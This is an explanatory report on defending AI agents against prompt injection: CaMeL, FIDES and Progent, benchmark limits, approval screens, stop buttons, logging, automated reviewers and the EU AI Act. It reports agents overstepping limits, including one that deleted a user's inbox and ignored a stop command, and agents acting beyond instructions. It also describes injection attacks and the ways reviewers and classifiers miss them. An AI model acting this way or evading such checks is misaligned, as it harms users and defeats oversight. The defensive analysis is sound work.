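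Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, running on OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of the tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended system. None of the injections that CaMeL is meant to stop were successful. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended system. Providers charge by the token (a fragment of text), so a company would pay nearly three times as much for the model.

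The loss of seven percentage points may not hold for cheaper models. When Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed about half as many tasks as the undefended agent. A weaker model probably has more trouble writing a correct program in advance.

### FIDES: hiding what would lower the label

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES so that the agent can choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one. When a tool returns text that would make the context untrusted, FIDES replaces that text with a variable name, as the dual LLM pattern does, but leaves trusted parts of the same result visible.

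A quarantined model can answer questions about the hidden text in a restricted format, and FIDES adds that format to the label. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block a sentence.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model returns "yes", then extracts the date and participants into a variable. The main model passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could put a false meeting in the calendar but couldn't make the main model call a different tool.

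FIDES enforces two main policies. An action with consequences requires a trusted context, and a message may go only to people who may read everything in it. In a test on AgentDojo using GPT-4o and a fixed attack, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without policies. FIDES let through 21 with its policies switched off and none with them on. Most of the reduction therefore came from hiding text, but the policy checks were needed to stop the remaining 21.

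The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three, which the researchers removed by hand. Across the systems they tested, they excluded calls that the policy had blocked, actions that the policy allowed (such as Slack messages without links), and attacks that only altered text. The result shows that no attack broke the policy, but some may still have done harm.

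The paper's headline result is that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent working under the same policies. Averaged across the benchmark's four settings, with no attack under way, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under policies grew to 16%.

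Some of these failures were intended, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent. One task succeeded by luck. The user asked the agent to change her password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged a transaction suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the untrusted subject line. The agent's context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change. The check shows that untrusted text didn't drive an action, but not that the action was sensible.

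### Progent: rules that a model writes

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks only the name and arguments of each tool call. A rule might allow Slack messages to one recipient or forbid transfers above a set amount. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

The necessary tool calls depend on the task, so a language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gets more information. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. But one of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger,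 which could lead the model to propose permission to send email as well.

To prevent this, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can be met. The solver looks for any call that the proposed rules would allow and the current rules block. If it finds none, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. Writing A(P) for the set of calls that rules P allow, every automatic change from P to P′ satisfies:

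A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of the proposed updates were expansions.

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task completion stayed about the same. In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, which was meant as a worst case. Automatic approval switches off the solver's guarantee, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well the rule-writing model resisted a fixed set of attacks. The success rate was 2.5% when the first set of rules stayed in force throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion.

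Progent also helped models that already resisted injection well. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The design assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as the plan-then-execute pattern does, so the shop couldn't let a model write refund rules from a customer's email. It would have to rely on Progent's fixed rules, which developers write by hand and later rules can't override.

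| System | Who writes the rules | What the code checks | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Developers write a policy for each tool | The origin and permitted readers of each argument | Whether a permitted value is true, and leaks through errors or the order of calls |
| FIDES | Developers label the data and choose the policies | The labels of the call and its arguments | Wrong labels, and leaks through the order of calls |
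| Progent | A model drafts them, and developers or users can add fixed ones | The tool's name and arguments | Where an argument came from, and misuse of a permitted action |

Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo contains 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. A test plants an attacker's instruction in data that the agent will read, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Nearly all the main figures reported for these systems come from AgentDojo.

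Its attacks are fixed texts written before the defences existed. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences inside the model also looked strong against fixed attacks until attackers adapted to them.

The attacks are also fairly easy to tell apart from the user's task. Xiang and colleagues point out that the attacker usually wants a different tool call, such as a Slack post in the middle of a summary. A real attacker might use the same tool as the user's task and change a transfer from $100 to $1,000. Rules that only list permitted tools would stop the Slack post but allow the altered transfer.

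Automatic scoring also introduces errors. Shi and colleagues corrected results for a Slack attack that AgentDojo counted as successful even when Progent had blocked it. They also excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because no rule about permitted calls would stop them. Costa and colleagues found that scoring can also overstate performance, because agents that couldn't read the necessary data got credit for tasks where the right response was to do nothing.

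### An independent test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an attack designed to defeat it. They are independent of Progent's designers, but their employer, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on the same principle. Their attack disguised the malicious action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

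| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent, standard attack | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The averages include the office tasks, where the agent ignored the injections even without a defence. Across the other tasks, attack success fell from about 39% to 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

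An attack designed for Progent should normally work at least as well as a standard one. The researchers think disguising the instruction made it sound less urgent, so the agent was less likely to follow it. If so, the 2.6% may result more from a weak attack than from a strong defence.

The team used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for both the agent and the rules, with one attack template and eight user tasks in each setting. Three runs gave similar results, so random variation is unlikely to explain the drop. But they didn't test an attack that uses only permitted actions, or one with automatically optimised wording.

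They also found that Progent hindered the agent much more than its designers had found. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without a defence but only 27.1% with Progent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A small model may write rules that block tools the agent needs, which would explain why there was no such drop in completed tasks with GPT-4o.

### Whether plans and rules can stay fixed

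CaMeL's program doesn't change once the model has written it. Xiang and colleagues argue that fixed plans fail when something unexpected happens, and that fixed policies have the same problem. For example, a coding agent investigating a crash may discover that it needs a log file from the live server. The agent has to read the log before anyone can tell which source files it should change, so nobody could have written the right list of permitted files at the start.

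CaMeL's payment policy requires the recipient to come from the user, which can block payments the user wants. A user who says "Please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com" wants the agent to take the recipient from an email or invoice, but the policy blocks this. The policy can also allow a payment for the wrong amount. If a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for flowers from a particular shop, the policy allows the payment because the user named Joe, even if a malicious web page supplied an inflated price.

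Better fixed rules could handle both payments. The company could keep a list of verified suppliers for the bill and cap any amount that comes from outside data. The crash investigation is a stronger argument for changing rules during the work, because the agent has to discover what it needs.

A system whose rules can change needs a way to decide which changes to accept. Progent's solver can prove that a change only removes permissions, but it can't determine whether a new permission serves the user's task. Xiang and colleagues argue that this judgement often requires a model, so they propose having one review a structured record of each change.

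Another of their proposals is to have the agent state each instruction it intends to follow, so that code can match the words against their source and block any instruction that came from untrusted text. They also suggest that a model could write a narrow check for each step. For example, an agent looking up a company's revenue would accept only a number from the correct cell of a table and ignore the surrounding paragraphs.

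These proposals come from a position paper that includes no experiments. A structured record may also contain something the attacker chose. If an agent proposes to fetch data from a new web address, a model given only the address may be no better than code at telling whether the address is safe.

AgentDojo has only six tasks that require a change of plan or permissions, too few to settle the dispute. CaMeL's score of 77% is therefore little evidence of how well it would do at debugging. Costa and colleagues found that in 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, the right calls or final answer depend on what the tools return. A program with branches could handle some of those tasks without replanning, so more tasks require reacting to data than require replanning.

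Xiang and colleagues also say that Progent remains open to attack because its rule-writing model reads untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise warns that a malicious tool result could loosen the rules. Neither criticism mentions the solver, and Xiang and colleagues cite Progent under an earlier title, so they may be describing an older version. With the solver, an attack can still produce a bad proposal, but the proposal takes effect only if someone approves it.

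The shop doesn't need to take a side, because its refund rules change when the owner changes the returns policy, not while the assistant is reading an email.

### Wrong labels and hidden leaks

Somebody has to decide which data is trusted, and an enforcer will apply that decision even if it is wrong. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields its attackers will use. If the shop labelled its order records trusted, an instruction in a customer's delivery notes would reach the model labelled as trusted.

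Narisetty and colleagues say that a deployed version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted. Labels also fail when a person moves the text. If an employee pastes a customer's email into the channel for staff commands, the code treats the email as a staff command.

Language models make labels hard to track because nobody can directly observe which part of the input produced a given output. FIDES therefore gives the output the label of everything the model read. This is safe, but a single untrusted sentence then restricts everything that follows. Siu and colleagues argue that a full security check would have to identify the input whose instruction the agent followed, and that current systems can only infer which input that was. Progent doesn't try to identify it. For example, Progent receives a request to refund order 4417, but no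 information about whether the number came from a record or a stranger.

Information can also leak without appearing in any message. Suppose an agent checks a supplier's website only when a customer's account is overdue. The request contains no customer data, but a supplier who knows which customer the agent is dealing with can infer from the visit that the account is overdue. Security researchers call this a side channel. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one through an indirect dependency of this kind and one through an error that an attacker could trigger.

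FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent passes on directly but not what an observer infers from the agent's choice of actions. A stricter property, noninterference, requires that nothing an attacker sees depends on secret data. The researchers rejected it because the agent could then make hardly any publicly visible calls after reading something confidential.

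All three systems also leave some text-only attacks unaddressed. For example, an email could cause the support assistant to draft a false promise of a free replacement, and a check on refunds wouldn't detect it.

### What the proofs cover

A formal proof can cover every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that no benchmark contains. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) gives definitions and proofs for agents that commit to a plan before reading untrusted text. Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the work, which is about 31,600 lines long.

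Many useful agents would violate noninterference. For example, Alice may want her assistant to send her availability to anyone who requests a meeting, even though this reveals something private to a stranger. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and enforcer but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing through it that they couldn't also learn through the reference agent.

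Alice's assistant is still relatively secure if an injected instruction makes it send her availability, which the attacker could have got with a genuine meeting request, but not if the instruction makes it send a password reset code, which no meeting request would have revealed.

The main result, the fence theorem, is that any fixed plan is relatively secure if an enforcer permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. If the agent reads an email and only later loses its ability to send messages, an injected call can go out in between. Withdrawing the tool before the agent reads a secret isn't enough either, because its memory may already hold private data from an earlier session.

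The theorem assumes that each injection produces a single call, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It also assumes that neither secrets nor the enforcer's refusals affect when the model follows an injection. The assumption about refusals may not hold in practice. For example, when Progent blocks a call, it returns an explanation and prompts the model to try something else.

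Dongol also proved or refuted relative security for 25 example agents, whose defences included spending limits, user approvals and CaMeL-style tags. Even an enforcer that blocks every call satisfies relative security, so developers still have to test whether an agent can complete its tasks.

The framework does not cover agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. It also does not cover attacks that make an agent act without disclosing anything. These are the shop's main worry, since a wrong refund costs money but need not reveal any data. In practice the fence would stop such a refund, but it would block legitimate refunds too, because the assistant starts every case by reading a customer's email and would then lose the refund tool.

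## Human approval, interruption and reversal

Code can check that a refund meets the returns policy, but it can't decide whether to make an exception for a customer who missed the thirty-day limit because she was in hospital. Xiang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a more fundamental reason to involve people than high risk, because even a perfect model couldn't resolve it alone. An agent told to summarise a user's urgent emails, for example, may have to ask her which ones she considers urgent.

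The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that people be able to approve an agent's actions before they happen, watch and interrupt the agent while it runs, and audit or reverse the results afterwards. Developers have to build the software for these controls in advance.

### Approval before an action

An approval screen that shows only `issue_refund(4417)` gives an employee almost nothing to judge. Even a fuller description can mislead her if the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only. An injected instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.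 The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right, but the file contains the raw rows, which the user had said not to send.

The researchers propose four principles for an approval request:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient from the monitoring software's own record, and check again if any of them changes after approval.
- State the combined effect of the action and the steps that led to it. Here, the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
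- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For an unusual refund, the shop's screen might read: "Refund $38 to the card that paid for order 4417, delivered 41 days ago. The policy allows 30 days. The customer writes that she was in hospital. You can cancel until noon tomorrow." *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. Ordinary code should fill in the amount, dates and deadline from the shop's records. If the model wrote the whole description, an instruction in the email could change what the employee reads as well as what the assistant does.

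### Monitoring and interruption

Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and it didn't stop when she told it to. A stop command typed into the conversation is more text for the model to interpret, so a dependable stop button has to act on the code around the model.

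For the support assistant, pressing the button should make the code:

1. Refuse every new tool call.
2. Revoke the assistant's credentials, along with those of any helper agents it has started, so that other services reject their requests.
3. Cancel the refunds waiting in the queue.
4. Finish or undo the step in progress. If the shop pays a refund but stops before recording it, the refund policy could allow a second payment after the restart.
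5. Preserve the logs and the state of the task for whoever investigates.

The agencies also warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. Suppose a fault makes the assistant issue a $38 refund every two seconds, and an employee notices after five minutes. By then the shop has paid 150 refunds, or $5,700. The agencies recommend software that detects unusual patterns and triggers an alert or a pause. If the shop normally pays 500 refunds a day, an automatic pause at 60 in one hour, about three times the average rate, would limit the loss to $2,280. The pause should cover only refunds, because otherwise an attacker who learned how to trigger it could shut down the whole support service.

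### Audit and reversal

Reversal is easiest when the action changed only the shop's own data. A versioned database keeps the old value whenever a record changes, so an employee can restore it later. The shop should link each change to the task that made it. Otherwise, undoing the assistant's mistakes might mean returning the whole database to yesterday's state and losing every genuine order placed since. The assistant must not be able to delete the old versions.

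The agencies recommend versioning the agent as well, so that its owner can return to a configuration that behaved well. For the shop, that means keeping earlier versions of the system prompt, tools and rules, and a record of which model the agent was using.

Restoring a database doesn't undo effects outside the shop's systems. For those, the shop needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the old one. It could ask a customer to repay a mistaken refund, or send a correction after an email with a false promise. Both depend on the customer's cooperation, and nothing can offset the disclosure of someone's address to a stranger.

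A delay can make some of these actions reversible. If the shop holds each refund for a day before sending it to the payment service, staff can delete mistaken refunds from the queue, but honest customers wait an extra day for their money.

### What logs must record

Suppose the shop discovers a wrong refund. To find out whether a person, the agent or a tool caused it, an auditor would need at least the following:

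| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who made the request | A logged-in customer, with the number of her email |
| Which agent acted | The support assistant under its own identity, with the versions of its prompt and model |
| What it requested | A refund for order 4417 |
| What the tool did | Refund tool, version 3, paid $38 |
| Who or what allowed it | The refund policy, or a named employee and the exact text she saw |
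| What information it used | The order record and the returns policy in force that day |

If the assistant requested a refund for order 4417 and the tool paid $380 for a $38 order, the error was in the tool. If the assistant named the wrong order, the error began with the assistant, although a rule or an employee's review may have failed to catch it. If an employee approved an exception that the screen described accurately, the employee is responsible for that decision.

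The shop has to record all this at the time because it may not be able to reproduce the error later. The agencies note that an agent can respond differently to prompts that appear identical. They also recommend checking an agent's reports of its actions against independent system logs, since the reports may be wrong.

Recording everything also produces huge logs, because they include long chains of reasoning and large contexts. The agencies describe much of this material as repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for oversight. If each of the shop's 5,000 daily emails produced eight log entries, reading all 40,000 at five seconds each would take more than 55 hours. The agencies advise combining automated analysis with human review, and prioritizing cases where a guardrail was triggered or a person refused an action. The shop should also review a random sample of ordinary cases, because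 an attack that triggers no alarm won't be among the priority cases.

### How often reviewers catch harmful requests

Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of approval prompts. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

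Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

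The decline suggests approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after too many requests. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system's output, may also have contributed, and the study can't separate the two. People might take more care with their own code than in a test environment. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic used the results to support an automated alternative that it sells, so independent replication would be valuable.

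Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar approval prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

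Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people judge approval requests. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, assigned each to one of four approval screens and gave each person twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
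| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People with the short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests even though they had only twelve to consider, so fatigue is only part of the problem. Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. Organising it by consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per screen, that difference could be chance. After statistical adjustment, the plausible range ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two fullest screens.

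### A refund queue with a tired reviewer

The number of harmful actions that get past a reviewer is:

harmful actions that pass = requests × share that are harmful × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

Suppose the shop sends all 500 daily refund requests to one employee, and 1% are harmful. If she catches 5% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's testers did after many prompts, she approves an average of 4.75 of the 5 harmful requests each day. At a minute each, the reviews take her whole day and prevent one harmful refund every four days. If the average refund is $38, her work saves the shop $9.50 a day.

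Suppose code pays the routine refunds and sends her only the 40 most doubtful requests each day, which take her 40 minutes to review. If those include four of the five harmful requests and she catches 60% of them, 2.6 harmful requests a day still get through. This result depends heavily on how well the code chooses. If it picked the 40 at random, they would include only 0.4 harmful requests a day on average, and she would catch 0.24. That is almost the same as the 0.25 she caught by reviewing everything, though it would take her less than a tenth of the time.

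The 60% is an assumption, roughly midway between the 45% and 76% of unsafe requests that volunteers caught using Hossain and colleagues' weakest and strongest screens. Half of the requests those volunteers reviewed were unsafe, and people may look less carefully when unsafe requests are rare.

### Fewer prompts, whole plans and automated reviewers

Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by writing standing rules. Yan compared three ways of supervising an agent in a study of 113 people without software backgrounds. Participants oversaw a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money.

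The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but protection got worse. Participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had approved 133 when prompted and "allow" rules had let through only 15, so fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to more careful decisions. Total supervision time wasn't reliably lower either, once Yan included the time to set the rules.

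Users also write rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that always allows certain shell commands, and many of these rules let the agent run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" silently widens what an agent may do. Automatic approval inside a sandbox avoids this, but only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

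Users can also approve a whole plan instead of each step, as they do with the coding agent Devin. In Claude Code, users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they would catch. Approving a plan also wouldn't have prevented the invoice leak, because "send the report to the auditor" could have been in the plan from the start.

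Automated reviewers, such as Anthropic's auto mode, replace most human approvals with a model's decisions. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default on several plans in August. Auto mode allows low-risk actions such as reading files or editing them within the project, where version control makes changes easy to review. A fast classifier that errs towards blocking checks the rest, and a slower check reconsiders whatever it flags. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and returns control to the user.

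The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This makes it harder for the agent, or an attacker who has hijacked it, to get an action approved by writing persuasive text.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six that auto mode had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Tired reviewers add very little to a good automated reviewer, though attentive ones might add more.

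Auto mode did less well on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, missing 17% of them (about nine). It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

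Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, no injected instruction succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious, unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

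Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, letting the monitor block actions cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode's classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of consent. At the garden shop, an automated reviewer should use the returns policy, rather than the user's messages, to decide what is authorized.

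### Choosing a control point

The agencies advise classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood of error and reversibility. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. Each extra request takes time and may make the reviewer less attentive.

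A simple rule combines these factors. Approval before an action is worthwhile if:

share that are harmful × share the reviewer catches × loss she can prevent > cost of one review

The preventable loss excludes anything the shop could recover afterwards. For a $38 refund in the full queue, approval prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.05 × $38, or about two cents, while a minute of an employee's time costs about 40 cents at $24 an hour. For a $600 refund on a lawnmower, if 5% of such requests are harmful and the employee catches 60% of those, approval prevents an expected loss of $18, so it is clearly worthwhile.

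If approval isn't worthwhile, the shop should rely on later reversal where it can. Frequent actions that it can't reverse need automatic limits and a pause. The rule doesn't suit actions that could cause a ruinous loss, because it uses an average, which hides the worst case. The shop should remove or split up the power to take such an action, however good its reviewers are.

| Action | Cost of an error | Can the shop undo it? | Times a day | Control |
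|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an email | None directly | Nothing to undo | 5,000 | No approval, with checks on what follows |
| Look up an order | Can expose an address | Not once the data has left | Up to 5,000 | A rule limits lookups to the customer's own orders, and an unusual rise triggers a pause |
| Draft a reply | None until someone sends it | A draft can be deleted, but a sent email can only be corrected | Up to 5,000 | Code sends standard replies, staff approve unusual ones, and an auditor checks a sample |
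| Issue a refund | Usually under $50 | Yes, during a one-day hold | 500 | Code pays up to $50 within an hourly limit, and staff approve larger amounts and exceptions |

If staff had to read all 5,000 drafts a day, they would probably start approving them by habit, as users of coding agents do.

### Widening and narrowing permissions

The shop won't know the real error rates when it launches the assistant. The agencies advise widening an agent's access in steps as evidence accumulates, which they call graduated autonomy. If the agent fails, its owner should take access away again. The agencies also advise setting triggers that automatically restrict the agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, but they leave the thresholds to each organisation.

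The shop could first let the assistant propose refunds while staff decide each case independently. If staff then compare the proposals with their own decisions and find no errors in *n* representative cases, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. That limit is 1% after 300 cases and 0.1% after 3,000. The shop might allow automatic refunds up to $20 after 300 error-free cases and up to $50 after 3,000.

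Staff must make their decisions before seeing the assistant's proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that if they only click "approve", a long run of approvals may reflect habit rather than good performance. The shop could measure their attention by occasionally adding a harmful request, with payment disabled, to the queue, as Anthropic did in its study.

Requests from ordinary customers also don't show how the assistant responds to attackers, so the shop needs to run attack tests before each increase in the limit. It could return the limit to $20 after two wrong refunds in a week, and cut it to zero after any refund that bypassed the policy. A new version of the model should start with a lower limit, because the evidence came from the old version.

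### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit its risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

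- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

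Article 14 doesn't set a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch. Warning reviewers about automation bias may help them stay aware of it, but Anthropic's results suggest that a company should also measure how often they catch harmful requests.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

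Annex III covers certain uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An assistant that answers questions about garden tools and pays small refunds is probably outside it. If the shop also used a model to screen job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk, so Article 14 would apply.

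## How control and lower risk are argued to pay

Policy enforcers, approval screens and one-day holds on refunds cost the garden shop money, and some of them make its assistant less useful. Companies that sell security products and advice argue that such controls pay for themselves by reducing losses from incidents, helping applications get approved and adopted within a company, giving access to regulated markets and large accounts, and earning customers' trust. A company could gain in one of these ways and lose in another. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies will rarely cause a loss, but it saves less staff time.

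### Smaller losses from incidents

IBM makes this argument in its annual report on data breaches. IBM (2026) put the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, based on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), an article for executives about the results, ends with links to its data security products. Security teams use the annual report to justify their next budget, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

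The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, attributed higher costs partly to shadow AI, AI tools that staff use without the company's approval. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. Rittenhouse and Johnson repeat that figure in their guidance, according to Help Net Security. Rittenhouse is in charge of several AWS security products.

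Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) puts the 2026 average cost of incidents involving shadow AI at $5.39 million, up from $4.63 million. This increase over time doesn't show how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach. If the 43% of incidents that involved shadow AI are a share of the same breaches as the overall average, the other breaches averaged about $4.69 million. That gives a rough estimate of $700,000 for the gap between the two groups, close to the 2025 figure.

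Neither gap measures what a control would save, because companies with a lot of shadow AI may also be larger or keep their data in more places. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) lists further limits of the 2026 edition. The sample was not random, and the researchers believe it favoured companies with mature security programmes. They extrapolated costs from interviews rather than from financial records, and looked at each cost factor in isolation.

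A sample of only breached companies also can't show whether a control prevents breaches, and it can make a good control look harmful. Suppose that among 100 companies without a control, ten have a breach costing $1 million and ten have one costing $9 million, an average of $5 million per breach. Another 100 companies have the control, which stops all the small breaches and half of the large ones. Their average breach costs $9 million, although their total losses are $45 million instead of $100 million. IBM's comparisons could therefore understate a control's value as easily as overstate it.

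Two of the factors in IBM's breach cost data relate to secure by design. Companies that built security into software development, a practice called DevSecOps, had breaches costing $253,805 less than average, the largest reduction among the factors IBM published. Companies with complex security systems had breaches costing $208,265 more than average, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep protective mechanisms simple. Each difference is about 4% or 5% of the average breach cost, small enough that company size or industry could explain it.

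The figures on attacks against AI systems are based on few cases. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. But only 21% of the 602 organisations, or about 126, reported an incident involving an AI model or application. The two most common types made up 27% each, so the average for prompt injection comes from 34 organisations at most.

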